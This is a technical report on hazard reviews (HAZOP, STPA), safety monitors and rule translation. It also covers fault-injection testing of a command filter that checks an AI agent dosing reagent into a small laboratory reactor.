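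Each kind of diagram has its own table of guide words. For a condition, "no" means the check never happens, "other than" means it gives the wrong answer, and "part of" means some of it is missing. "Early" and "late" mean the check happens at the wrong moment, and "as well as" means something unexpected is also true. One of Guiochet's robots helps frail patients stand up if its battery has enough charge. With "no", the robot starts on a weak battery and stops halfway, and the patient may fall. With "other than", the battery is fine but the robot's estimate is wrong, so it refuses to help and the patient is confused. In a safety filter, the first failure would be a missed hazard and the second a false rejection.

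The same words can reveal problems with the reactor's temperature rule that don't show up in its text. "No" could mean an unplugged probe. "Other than" could mean a probe that hangs above the liquid in a half-empty vessel and measures warm air while the contents are cold. "Early" could mean that the filter checks the temperature when the agent queues a dose, ten minutes before the pump starts.

Guiochet reports the use of the method in three projects. The counts below add together the deviations from use cases and sequence diagrams.

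| Robot | Deviations considered | Found meaningful | Led to a recommendation | Distinct hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile arm working beside factory staff | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| Walking aid for frail patients | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| Mobile arm carrying boxes of parts | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month. A second person from Guiochet's laboratory then revised it, and there was a discussion with experts. The analyst could work mostly alone because the experts had already helped to draw the diagrams. The analyst listed any assumptions for the experts to confirm. The project with the most deviations had the fewest meaningful ones but the most hazards, so a long worksheet is poor evidence of a thorough review.

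For the walking aid, Guiochet compared the HAZOP-UML results with a preliminary hazard analysis that a safety analyst and robotics experts had done in a workshop. The workshop had found six of the 16 hazards, and HAZOP-UML found all 16. The ten new ones included a robot that gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency and an alarm that goes off too often without cause. The analyst found some hazards only in the use cases and others only in the sequence diagrams, but found no further hazards in the state machine after working through another 215 deviations. These results are encouraging, but they compare one review with another, and the analysts had trained in the laboratory that invented the method. Guiochet also leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electrocution and explosion, so a chemistry laboratory could not rely on HAZOP-UML alone.

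Guiochet's group has since used the method as a first step in building independent safety monitors for autonomous robots. These monitors do much the same job as a laboratory safety filter.

### Asking when a command is unsafe

Leveson developed a different method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that the assumptions about accident causes behind HAZOP and other tools of its age are no longer complete. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, describe her as treating safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even when every component works correctly, because the components interact badly.

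An STPA analyst draws a diagram of the controllers, the equipment and the signals between them. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long.

| Control action | Unsafe if given | Unsafe if withheld | Unsafe if mistimed | Unsafe if cut short or prolonged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose reagent | The contents are cold or unstirred | Never, in this process | It starts before the contents reach 60 °C | The pump runs on after the stirrer stops |
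| Cool the jacket | Reagent is still arriving and needs warmth to react | The contents are overheating | It starts after the reaction has run away | Cooling stops while the reaction still gives off heat |
| Turn the stirrer | Reagent has already collected unmixed | Reagent is in the vessel | It starts after dosing has begun | It stops before the last reagent has reacted |

Many of these cells repeat what HAZOP found. The "withheld" column adds an important check, because a filter works by withholding commands. For every command that a rule could block, the team has to ask whether blocking it could cause harm, as blocking a cooling command could.

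The entry for giving the stirrer command is also new. Suppose the motor stalls during a dose and the agent notices the low speed. The obvious response is to set the stirrer back to 250 rpm, and all six rules would pass that command. After a ten-minute stall, this would mix in 40 mL of reagent at once. The cut-out almost removes this hazard because it stops the pump within about a second, after less than 0.1 mL has entered.

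In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used STPA and SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP, to study a two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. SHARD applies five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) to the information and services that pass between parts of a system. Many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states, with no component failing. An AI agent that sends commands to a reactor based on a slightly outdated record can go wrong in the same ways.

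People who compare these methods have usually developed one of them. Guiochet, who developed HAZOP-UML, objects that STPA does not model scenarios and that it represents users as "controllers", which he finds unclear where people and robots work together. Neither he nor Leveson, who developed STPA, is a neutral judge. A small laboratory does not have to choose between the methods, because it can add the four STPA questions to a HAZOP with one more table.

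### How much reviews miss

Mocellin and colleagues state that a HAZOP is not guaranteed to find all the important deviations, and that its formal structure can make people think it has. Researchers have mostly measured how much reviews miss by working backwards from accidents.

Park, Bansod and colleagues (2017), in *A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios*, report a count by Mark Kaszniak of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents. Of 46 accident reports that the board published between 1998 and 2008, 21 involved a problem with hazard analysis. In nine, the company had done no analysis; in eight, the analysis had ignored lessons from past incidents; and in four, it had missed a credible scenario. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, Kaszniak (2009) says that hazards remain undetected or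 unappreciated because the techniques are misapplied. The eight cases of ignored lessons may be the most useful to a laboratory, since reading about earlier accidents takes little effort.

Németh and Cameron (2018), in *Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems*, cite a study of 100 industrial losses of more than $50 million each between 1996 and 2015. Hazard analysis played a part in 28% of the losses not caused by a mechanical integrity failure. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, write that post-incident studies commonly find that reviews had identified only half of the important scenarios.

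These figures probably exaggerate how much a typical review misses. An accident that a HAZOP prevented leaves no report, so a sample of accidents contains mainly cases where the review failed. Even so, "half" is a good reason not to treat a finished worksheet as a complete list.

Hazard reviews may be especially weak on the stages that laboratories go through every day. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, estimate that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance with the plant running. They work for a consultancy in the field, so the figure may reflect the analyses they see. A large plant may run for months between shutdowns, but a laboratory reactor may start and stop with every experiment. A review that covered only the dosing step would miss the hazards of rinsing the vessel or opening it while it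 is hot.

Comparing two teams' hazard reviews avoids the bias in accident reports. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a project in which seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store. They all received the same documents and could question the plant's staff, but they used different methods, including HAZOP. The teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, though every team identified the most important hazardous events. This is the most favourable evidence available for hazard reviews, but the comparison could not reveal a hazard that all seven teams overlooked. Filter rules also depend on details, such as whether the stirrer stops before or during a dose, and the teams' scenarios differed at that level.

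The teams agreed much less about how often accidents would happen. For the rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, their estimates ran from 1.5 in 10 million to 3.7 in 1,000 per year. For pipes, part of the spread came from different assumptions about the equipment, with one team counting 10 metres of a feed pipe and another counting 1,000. Because professionals' estimates can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, a laboratory should not accept a risk based on someone's guess that the accident happens once in 1,000 years. "Pump and stirrer stop together, with little unreacted reagent present" is a better reason, because a colleague can check it.

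HAZOP also considers one deviation at a time, and Mocellin and colleagues point out that it poorly represents how a deviation spreads from one part to another. The reactor's matrix has this weakness. It lists the temperature rule and the cut-out as two safeguards against cold dosing, but both rely on the same probe, so both fail if it reads 65 °C when the contents are at 20 °C. A reviewer who asks, for each row, which single fault would defeat all the safeguards should find this problem.

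### Language models as reviewers

A language model can fill in a HAZOP worksheet in minutes. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same instructions and the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments, then compared their worksheets with an expert's. The cheapest worksheet cost about one cent. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, at 34.3 per worksheet, but even at the highest validity rate only about 13 of those would have been valid.

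A worksheet can resemble an expert's and still be wrong. For the reactor, it could list "no stirring" with the cause "jacket too hot" and the consequence "reagent flows back into the bottle". All three phrases belong in a reactor HAZOP, but the combination makes no sense. Older software had a similar problem. Pasman and Rogers report that reviewers judged only about 10 to 30% of the scenarios from HAZID, a rule-based program from around 2000, to be correct and useful, although the developers of other programs claimed much better results.

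GPT-4o dates from 2024 and models have improved greatly since, so a current model would probably do better. For finding missing rules, though, the proportion of valid suggestions matters less than the number of real hazards the model fails to mention. A chemist can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, and one good suggestion that the team had overlooked can justify the whole exercise. A high validity rate doesn't show that the model missed few hazards, because a model that listed only "overflow" would have a perfect score.

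The safeguards the models suggested were also mostly procedural, meaning they relied on people doing something, such as checking a gauge. Such measures do little in an unattended laboratory. A laboratory that asks a model for suggestions could ask specifically for physical changes and for conditions that software can check.

Given Fischhoff's findings about incomplete lists, the team should finish its own table before it looks at the model's, so that the model adds to the list without limiting it. It also seems wise to use a different model for the review than the one that runs the experiments, because a single model may overlook the same hazards when it plans and when it reviews.

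### What a small laboratory can afford

A full HAZOP rarely suits a university laboratory. Mocellin and colleagues describe studies that took dozens of revisions and several hundred hours of meetings and technicians' time, while a master's degree takes less than two years. Hiring an outside company can cost more than the equipment. Researchers also change reagents and conditions too often for a formal committee to keep up. Mocellin and colleagues recommend a less demanding method for such changes. They still recommend a review, citing estimates that universities have a far higher accident rate than the chemical industry.

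The reactor is small enough for a shortened review. It has three commands and four recorded states: jacket temperature, contents temperature, stirrer speed and volume. Applying seven guide words to these seven items gives 49 combinations for the dosing step, which take about two and a half hours at three minutes each. This pace is realistic, since Guiochet's analysts spent less than five minutes per deviation on average, and a team can dismiss meaningless combinations in seconds. The review also fits into a morning. Pasman and Rogers consider that the sensible limit for one day, because people tire and get much less done in the afternoon. A second morning could cover heating, emptying and cleaning.

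Mocellin and colleagues would start with the written procedure and a demonstration of the equipment. The demonstration is useful even for people who use the reactor every week. If the technician switches off the stirrer while the pump is pumping water, everyone sees that the pump keeps running. After the review, the laboratory changes the equipment and the procedure, and the committee and the head of department sign the final document.

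For a new reagent in the same reactor, a what-if review of one page may be enough. This is a looser method in which people ask questions without working through guide words, so it depends more on their experience. For the reactor, the questions could be:

- How much heat does the reagent release per millilitre, and how far would the whole dose heat the contents?
- How quickly does it react at the temperature of the dose?
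- What happens if the power fails halfway through?
- What does it do if it meets the previous reagent in the pump's tubing?

Whether the 60 °C limit still makes sense depends on the answer to the second question. If nobody knows the answer, the chemist can add a few millilitres by hand and watch the temperature before letting an agent dose 150 mL overnight.

A laboratory can also get a second opinion by asking a chemist from another group to spend an hour on the review. The chemist should list the hazards before seeing the first team's matrix, and the laboratory can then compare the two row by row. Any hazard that appears only on the chemist's list goes into the matrix. If there are many of these, the first review was not thorough enough and the laboratory should repeat it.

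Some hazards will need no rule. If the laboratory feeds the pump from a bottle that holds only 150 mL, no error by the agent, the filter or the pump can deliver more than that unless someone refills the bottle. The bottle limits how much reagent can build up even when the software is wrong, but it cannot prevent cold dosing.

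## Turning hazards and written guidance into executable rules

The hazard review listed the reactor's dangers in ordinary words, such as "heat builds up faster than the jacket removes it". A filter needs rules that specify which commands to check, which reading to compare with which number, and what to do if the comparison fails. A laboratory can start from a hazard and work out a rule that prevents it, as engineers do with SMOF, a method from the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS. Or it can translate the rules already written in its manuals and data sheets. Yang and colleagues built LabGuard, their filter for simulated laboratory robots, to do this translation.

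### Starting from the hazard

Guiochet's group at LAAS-CNRS developed SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework) for robots that share a space with people. Its monitors can refuse commands and also take action, such as braking, so they do the jobs of both the reactor's filter and its pump cut-out. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers usually choose the rules for such monitors ad hoc, and existing monitors have few responses beyond drastic ones such as cutting the power permanently.

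*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) explains the method with a robot that must not go too fast. The engineer takes the hazard from a HAZOP and rewrites it as a safety invariant, *v* < *v*max, where *v* is a speed that the monitor can measure. The robot is in a safe state until its speed enters a margin just below the limit. Inside the margin, it is in a warning state, one step away from breaking the invariant. At *v*max or above, it is in a catastrophic state, which the model treats as irreversible.

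The engineer also lists the available interventions, with the effect of each and the conditions under which it works. For example, braking stops the speed from rising, but only if the monitor brakes as soon as the speed enters the margin. A robot that has been in the margin for a while could be so close to the limit that braking would come too late.

A model checker, which is a program that explores every sequence of states a model allows, then tests two properties:

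- **Safety**, written AG ¬*cata*: on every path, the system never enters a catastrophic state.
- **Permissiveness**, written AG EF *s* for each non-catastrophic state *s*: wherever the system has got to, some path still leads to *s*.

Without the second property, a monitor that kept the brakes on forever would pass. SMOF tries combinations of interventions and warning states and returns those that satisfy both properties. For the speed limit, it finds only one: brake whenever the speed is in the margin.

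### The reactor's upper temperature limit

The reactor can boil over at the top of its temperature range, so the invariant is that its contents stay below 100 °C. The cut-out stops the pump at 85 °C, which leaves 85 to 100 °C as the margin. The model has six states because the pump can be off or running in each of three temperature ranges.

| Contents | Pump off | Pump running |
|---|---|---|
| Below 85 °C | Safe | Safe |
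| 85 °C to just under 100 °C | Warning | Warning |
| 100 °C or hotter | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The model also needs to describe how the reactor can move between these states. The temperature changes by one band at a time, and it cannot go from the middle band to the top one in a step that ends with the pump off. If the cut-out stops the pump in the middle band and keeps it off, both properties hold. No path reaches 100 °C, and the other states stay reachable because the jacket never gets hotter than 80 °C, so the contents cool down and the pump can restart.

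A filter that could only refuse commands would fail the safety test, because a dose started at 65 °C could heat the contents past 85 °C and on to boiling without any further command.

The proof assumes that a margin of 15 °C is wide enough. Masson sizes margins by a worst-case analysis of how fast the system changes and how long the monitor takes to detect a change and respond. The reactor's fastest permitted dose is 5 mL/min, which releases 4 kJ per minute. The 600 mL in the vessel needs 1.2 kJ to warm by 1 °C, so the contents warm by 3.3 °C per minute if the jacket removes no heat. They can get hotter than 85 °C before the warming stops, for several reasons.

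| Reason | Extra warming |
|---|---|
| The probe lags, so its reading is 30 seconds old | 1.7 °C |
| The probe may read 1 °C too low | 1.0 °C |
| The relay takes a second to stop the pump | 0.1 °C |
| About 5 mL of reagent in the vessel has yet to react | 3.3 °C |
| Total | 6.1 °C |

The cut-out therefore has about 9 °C to spare. Cooling the jacket instead of stopping the pump would need a much wider margin because the thermostat has to cool the fluid and the glass before it can cool the contents. If that takes four minutes while the pump keeps running, the contents warm by another 13.3 °C. With the probe's lag and error, the total is 16 °C, and the vessel boils over.

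Engineers who design automatic shutdowns make the same comparison using time. *Process Safety Time*, from the equipment users' association EEMUA, quotes the standard definition of process safety time as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function doesn't act. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) counts from the trip point instead, because the time of the failure may be unknown. A common rule of thumb is for the shutdown to take less than half the process safety time. At 3.3 °C per minute, the reactor's contents take 4.5 minutes to go from 85 to 100 °C. The pump cut-out takes about half a minute, which meets the rule, but jacket cooling would take all 4.5 minutes.

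The unused half allows for ageing, since deposits slow sensors down and make valves stick. If residue on the reactor's probe delayed its reading by two minutes, the contents would overshoot by 11 °C instead of 6 °C. The cut-out would still work, but with less than 4 °C to spare. Dearden recommends measuring the response when the equipment is new and again at each periodic test.

A laboratory should also measure the lag of its own vessel. In *Assessment of overall heat transfer coefficient models*, Johnson, Heggs and Mahmud (2016) heated and cooled water in jacketed glass reactors of 0.5 and 5 litres. The usual model, which ignores the heat stored in the vessel and the heat lost to the room, was wrong by 2.4 °C on average over 150 minutes. A model that included both was wrong by 0.3 °C. The heat stored in the vessel mattered more in the smaller reactor, and the researchers caution against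 using heat-transfer values from the literature. An average error of 2.4 °C would be tolerable with the reactor's 15 °C margin, but not with a margin of 3 °C.

### How far the proof depends on the model

The model checker's proof covers only the six states. In the earlier example of mismatched units, the pump delivered 60 mL/min instead of 5. At that rate the contents warm by 40 °C per minute, so a 30-second-old reading is 20 °C too low. The contents would boil before the probe showed 85 °C, although the proof would be unchanged.

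Cold dosing breaks a different assumption, because unreacted reagent builds up and can heat the contents even with the pump off. The model cannot represent this because it has no variable for unreacted reagent. The proof therefore relies on the rate rule and the temperature rule, and the laboratory should record this dependence next to the proof in case somebody later wants to relax either rule.

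The permissiveness test can also pass a rule that blocks normal work. Suppose a technician lowers the cut-out from 85 to 62 °C. The middle band now runs from 62 to 100 °C, and the test passes because every non-catastrophic state is still reachable. But the normal dose runs at 65 °C, so the pump would stop during every experiment. SMOF also lets users write permissiveness properties for particular tasks, which here could require that a 37-minute dose at 65 °C can run to the end.

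### What happened on the robots

LAAS-CNRS has applied SMOF to a factory robot from Kuka, an airport robot from Sterela and a livestock-feeding robot from Kuhn. None of them handles chemicals, but the difficulties in the first two would be familiar in a laboratory.

Sterela's robot drives along runways at night and measures the brightness of the lamps. A HAZOP of the robot covered 1,623 deviations and identified ten hazards, of which a monitor could address four. The other six needed operating rules or changes to the robot's structure. For one of the four, entering a forbidden zone, the only intervention was a full stop. SMOF found no solution at first, because a robot that stops at the edge of the zone stays there and can never again reach the states further away. Masson therefore used a weaker test, which requires only that each state be reachable from the start, and accepted that a person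 would have to move the robot.

Preventing collisions was harder. The robot has to hold its sensor 15 to 20 cm above each lamp without touching anything taller, and its original laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp from a person. Because the only intervention was a full stop, the only safe strategy stopped the robot at every lamp. The engineers added a third scanner and a new intervention that limits turns towards the lamps. Trying to write the rule had shown them that a sensor was missing. The same would happen with the reactor if staff tried to write a volume rule that accounted for solvent poured in by hand.

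A simplified model of the collision problem had 16 warning states, and a more realistic one, with several obstacles of different sizes, had 94. SMOF could not solve the realistic model because its thorough search took too long and its fast search ended after four minutes without a solution. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the simplified model, and the model checker confirmed that it was safe and permissive. LAAS-CNRS warns that writing and checking such rules by hand can be tedious and error-prone. A small laboratory could still reasonably use a model checker this way, since it probably already has candidate rules and needs to know whether any sequence of commands defeats them.

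The factory robot carries open boxes and must not tilt them too far. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted, so no safe strategy existed. One solution was to weaken the invariant and allow tilting in the storage area, where parts would fall only a short way. The other was to let the monitor lock the gripper, which preserved the original invariant. The proof would also have succeeded with the weaker invariant, but anyone who saw only the result "safe" would not know that boxes could still spill.

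In both studies the engineers chose the readings, margins and interventions, and turned the hazards into invariants themselves. Masson notes that no method exists for deriving invariants from hazards, so this step depends on the user's expertise. SMOF models each invariant separately and then checks the strategies together, but the user still has to list which interventions are incompatible.

### Starting from written rules

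Most laboratories already have written safety rules. LabGuard uses a language model to translate each sentence into a record with six fields. The table shows one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient in bleach), next to the reactor's temperature rule in the same form.

| Field | Acid and bleach | Reactor's temperature rule |
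|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Temperature constraint |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | The reagent |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix | Start dosing |
| Condition | The receiving container holds nothing incompatible | The contents are at 60 °C or hotter |
| Severity | High | High |
| Intervention | Block | Block |

Ordinary software turns the record into a check. It uses the constraint type to choose a ready-made function from a library, the list of actions to determine when the function runs, and the substances and condition to configure it. The language model is not used once the robot is moving, so the same command and state always produce the same result.

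To train the translator, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from the hazard statements in the chemical database PubChem, 50 written by experts for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. Rewording the rules gave 812 examples. Five annotators with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed every rule and rewording, and at least three had to agree on the labels. The rules fall into 15 constraint types, and chemical incompatibility is the most common.

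Before a translated rule takes effect, the software checks that every required field is present, that entries such as the constraint type come from the permitted lists, that each chemical is in the register of substances, and that the condition is in a form it can run. It rejects or flags any record that fails. These schema checks would catch a misspelt chemical or a temperature rule with no condition, but not "80 °C or hotter" in place of "60 °C or hotter", because both are valid temperature conditions. Someone also needs to repair each rejected rule, because the filter runs without it until then.

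### Translation errors and missing checks

The 23.1% rate of exact matches mentioned earlier comes from training the translator on three of the four groups of documents and testing it on the fourth. The same language model without this training reached 11.4%. The trained translator was much better at deciding which actions a rule covers, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary actions. When it was tested on the nine rules about hydrochloric acid, which it had not seen in training, exact matches rose to 57.2%. An unfamiliar style of document therefore seems to cause more trouble than an unfamiliar chemical, though nine rules are too few to be sure.

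The next test ran the translated rules against 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe.

| Source of the translations | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | Safe scenarios blocked, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained translator | 41 | 7 |
| Human annotators | 54 | 4 |

The trained translator missed 29 unsafe scenarios. Perfect translations would have caught 13 of them. The other 16 are the scenarios mentioned earlier for which the library has no check, such as those with heat-releasing reactions. The annotators' rules also blocked four safe scenarios, which suggests a problem with the checks, since the annotators' translations were correct by definition.

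The buildup of unreacted reagent in cold contents is a heat-release hazard of this kind. The reactor's temperature rule still fits into the six fields because the laboratory replaced the amount of unreacted reagent, which its software cannot calculate, with temperature, which a probe can measure. Similar substitutes might allow some of the 16 scenarios to fit into the fields, but a chemist needs to confirm that each substitute prevents the harm.

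Catch rates were nearly the same on unseen sources (58.2%) as when the training and test examples came from the same mixture (58.6%). A looser score for how well the conditions matched fell from 87.5 to 20.4 on unseen sources. The paper elsewhere gives that second figure as 36.7, so the looser score is not a reliable guide. Yang and colleagues explain that much of the safety comes from running the right check at the right time. For example, the incompatibility check looks the two chemicals up in a table, so a badly written condition does little harm. The reactor's 60 °C limit is in no such table, so no later step will correct that number if the translator gets it wrong.

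### A fall from 39.5% to 23.8%

Yang and colleagues' main result is that LabGuard reduces unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. According to the paper's detailed results, the 39.5% comes from robots with a filter whose rules were written by the untrained language model, not from robots without a filter. Simple keyword patterns gave 34.2%, so the trained model improved on them by about 10 percentage points. The figures varied considerably between the four groups of documents, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points for the best system and 8.9 for the untrained one.

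In the main runs, the safety layer logged the violations, so a hazard for which it had no rule would not be counted. The closest thing to a comparison with no filter is a separate test on a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, in which an offline checker scored every run. Violations fell from 2.8 per attempt without the safety layer to 0.6 with it, and the robot completed the task in 40% of attempts instead of 10%. This is better evidence that the filter helps, but it covers only one task.

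All of these results come from simulation. Yang and colleagues state that real laboratories would add sensor noise, calibration errors and robot movements that the simulator does not reproduce. The simulated state also contains the identity, volume and temperature of the substance in every container, which few laboratories know so reliably. LabGuard demonstrates that a written sentence can be turned into a running check, and shows where information is lost in the process.

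### Well formed and wrong

A translated rule can pass every schema check and still differ in meaning from the original. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) calls these errors "silent failures". In one of its aerospace examples, a requirement stated that a navigation system in a certain mode would eventually output one of four types of result. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote a formula that required one of the four at every moment in that mode. The opposite error would be worse for the reactor. If "stop the pump when the stirrer stops" became "stop the pump at some point after the stirrer stops", the pump could run for another half hour without breaking the rule.

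Models have improved since, but the problem remains. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, reports that language models usually get the form of a specification right but often get its meaning wrong. It found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. A model checker given a wrong formula can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with 11 of 15 requirements scoring at or near perfect, but it still recommends that a person check complex requirements that use "if … then".

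Many filter rules are conditionals, and "only if" is especially easy to misread. The reactor's stirrer rule allows a dose only if the stirrer runs at 200 rpm or more. A translator could write this as "if the stirrer runs at 200 rpm or more, allow the dose". In a default-deny filter where one permission is enough to let a command through, that version would allow any well-stirred dose, even one that would overflow the vessel.

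Sometimes a written rule is ambiguous. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, studied 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine. They had a language model translate each requirement five times, then used a solver to look for values on which the translations gave different results. For a rule about the temperature of the dialysis fluid, one version excluded both 33 °C and 40 °C, another included both, and a third included only 40 °C. Twelve of the 64 requirements produced more than one meaning, and rewording reduced each of the 12 to one. The method gives the reviewer a short question that a chemist can answer in seconds, such as whether exactly 60 °C is warm enough. Five matching translations are weaker evidence, because one model can mistranslate a sentence the same way five times.

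Hall and Eiers also translated each formula into English and back into a formula, and all 64 kept their meaning. This shows that the formulas can be put into words without losing meaning, but it cannot show that they match the original requirements, because the test only compares one formula with another. If the original translation from requirement to formula had changed "contents" to "jacket", the round trip would preserve the error.

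### What a reviewer should compare

Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence tests whether the rule kept the sentence's meaning. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe a formal specification in plain English without seeing the requirement it came from. A second model then compared the description with the requirement. Hiding the requirement matters because a reader who has just seen "remove the first element of the list" expects the specification to do that and may not notice that it removes the last one.

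They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications, taken from textbook programs and mathematics competitions. Their score averages the proportion of good pairs accepted and the proportion of faulty pairs caught. Across the four formal languages, a single model that saw both texts at once scored 80 to 84, and the two-step method scored 88 to 93. Letting the second model see the specification as well lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points. In a version where the second model did see it, the advantage over a well-instructed single model shrank as the models got stronger and almost vanished for the strongest. None of the pairs were laboratory rules, and even the best score leaves errors, so the method can help a human reviewer but not replace one.

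A person can do the same with the reactor. Suppose the laboratory's manual says "Do not add reagent until the solution has reached 60 °C", and the translator writes a condition requiring the jacket temperature to be at least 60 °C. The record passes the schema checks. A colleague who has not seen the manual reads the record and writes "The filter blocks a dose unless the jacket is at 60 °C or hotter." Comparing this sentence with the manual's shows that the rule checks the temperature of the jacket instead of the solution.

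That difference is dangerous because the contents warm more slowly than the jacket. If the contents start at 20 °C with the jacket at 65 °C, and the gap shrinks by 63% every 15 minutes, they take 33 minutes to reach 60 °C. After five minutes they are at only 33 °C, but the mistranslated rule would already let the agent dose.

The reviewer can go through the back-translation one part at a time. Every error in the last column of the table could pass a schema check.

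| Part of the rule | Question | Possible error in the reactor's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Does it cover every command that can cause the harm? | It covers "start dosing" but not "rinse" |
| Reading | Is it the same physical quantity? | Jacket temperature instead of contents |
| Comparison | Is the direction right, and what happens exactly at the limit? | It blocks doses at 60 °C or hotter |
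| Number and unit | Do they match the equipment? | 5 mL per second instead of per minute |
| Timing | When does the filter check, and for how long? | It checks when the agent queues the dose |
| Missing reading | What is the verdict if the sensor is offline? | The dose passes |
| Response | Does it block, change or only log the command? | It logs a cold dose and lets it run |

A few concrete cases also help, because people judge examples more reliably than formulas. Before anyone runs the translated temperature rule, the chemist could write down the right verdict for contents at 59, 60 and 61 °C, and for contents at 33 °C in a jacket at 65 °C. The last case would expose the jacket error even if the reviewer had overlooked it.

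The reviewer should also compare the manual's sentence with the hazard it addresses, because even a perfect translation of the stirrer rule would not by itself keep the stirrer running during a dose.

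## Testing the rules by planting faults

A reviewer can read all of the reactor's rules and still overlook a wrong number. The laboratory can test whether anything else would catch such an error by making similar errors on purpose. This technique is called fault injection. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulation, defines it as deliberately disturbing chosen components or signals while a system runs. Each of its tests has fixed random seeds so that other people can repeat it exactly.

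### Four places to plant a fault

A tester can plant faults in the commands, the laboratory state, the filter's own software or the rules.

| Place | Fault planted on the reactor | Safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The agent asks for 40 mL/min instead of 4 | The rate rule blocks the dose |
| Laboratory state | The stirrer reading stays at 250 rpm after the motor stops | The filter refuses the dose or the cut-out stops the pump |
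| Filter | The filter crashes or takes a minute to answer | The pump stays off until a verdict arrives |
| Rules | The jacket limit says 800 °C instead of 80 °C | A stored test fails before the rule takes effect |

Faulty commands are the easiest faults to plant because the filter can check them with the pump unplugged. They should include plausible mistakes as well as absurd values. For example, an agent could swap two steps and request a dose before starting the stirrer.

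In a state fault, the command is reasonable but the filter's information is wrong. *BT-Agent* (2026), a system for agents that control robots, includes a schedule of such faults. The robot's position reading may be old or missing, or the robot may stop short of its target. In some of the planted faults, a step is reported as successful even though it is incomplete. Each faulty run has a matching normal run with the same task and settings, which makes it easier to see what the fault changed.

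On the reactor, a tester could freeze the stirrer reading at 250 rpm and switch off the motor. If the frozen reading carries an old timestamp, the filter can refuse any dose that relies on a reading more than, say, ten seconds old. If the sensor itself is stuck and keeps sending 250 rpm with the current time, the filter would not detect the fault. The cut-out uses the same sensor, so it would not stop the pump either. The tester could also fill the reagent bottle with dyed water to simulate wrong contents. All six rules would allow the dose, since none of them depends on what is in the bottle.

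Planting a fault in the filter shows what happens to a command when no verdict arrives. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), researchers placed small programs between AI agents and the resources they use, including tools and safety checks. These programs could trigger a fault on a chosen call and logged each fault separately, which gave a reliable record of what had gone wrong and where. A similar program on the reactor could hold back the filter's verdict for a minute. If the software that forwards commands treats a missing verdict as approval, the pump will start.

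Restarting the filter can be worse than crashing it, because a filter that keeps the vessel's volume only in memory may restart with a record of 0 mL. It would then allow a 500 mL dose into a vessel that already holds 600 mL. It would also lose the record that a dose ended ten minutes ago, so the keep-stirring rule would let the agent stop the stirrer. A tester can check both cases in a few minutes by restarting the filter and sending the two commands with the pump unplugged.

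The tester also needs a way to recognise failure. Zizyte and colleagues altered the values in recorded messages and fed them to the software of autonomous systems. They found 27 bugs in one ground vehicle, and would have missed 22 of them if they had looked only for crashes and not checked safety conditions. On the reactor, a balance under the reagent bottle could show, independently of the filter's log, whether any liquid leaves the bottle while the stirrer is stopped.

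### Changing the rules to test the tests

Planting a fault in the rules mainly tests the laboratory's stored tests. The method is called mutation testing, and Gurbuz, Tekinerdogan and colleagues (2024), in *Test suite assessment of safety-critical systems using safety tactics*, describe it for software whose failure could cause injury. The tester makes one small change, which creates a "mutant", and runs the tests. If the mutant behaves differently from the original in at least one test, the tests have killed it. If not, the mutant is still alive and the tests need improving. Some mutants always behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. The score leaves out these equivalent mutants:

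mutation score = 100 × killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The reactor's jacket rule allows a set point of at most 80 °C. Suppose the laboratory has two test suites for this rule. The first tests 20 °C, which the filter should pass, and 200 °C, which it should block. The second tests 79 and 80 °C, which it should pass, and 81 °C, which it should block. The table shows how the two suites perform against seven mutants.

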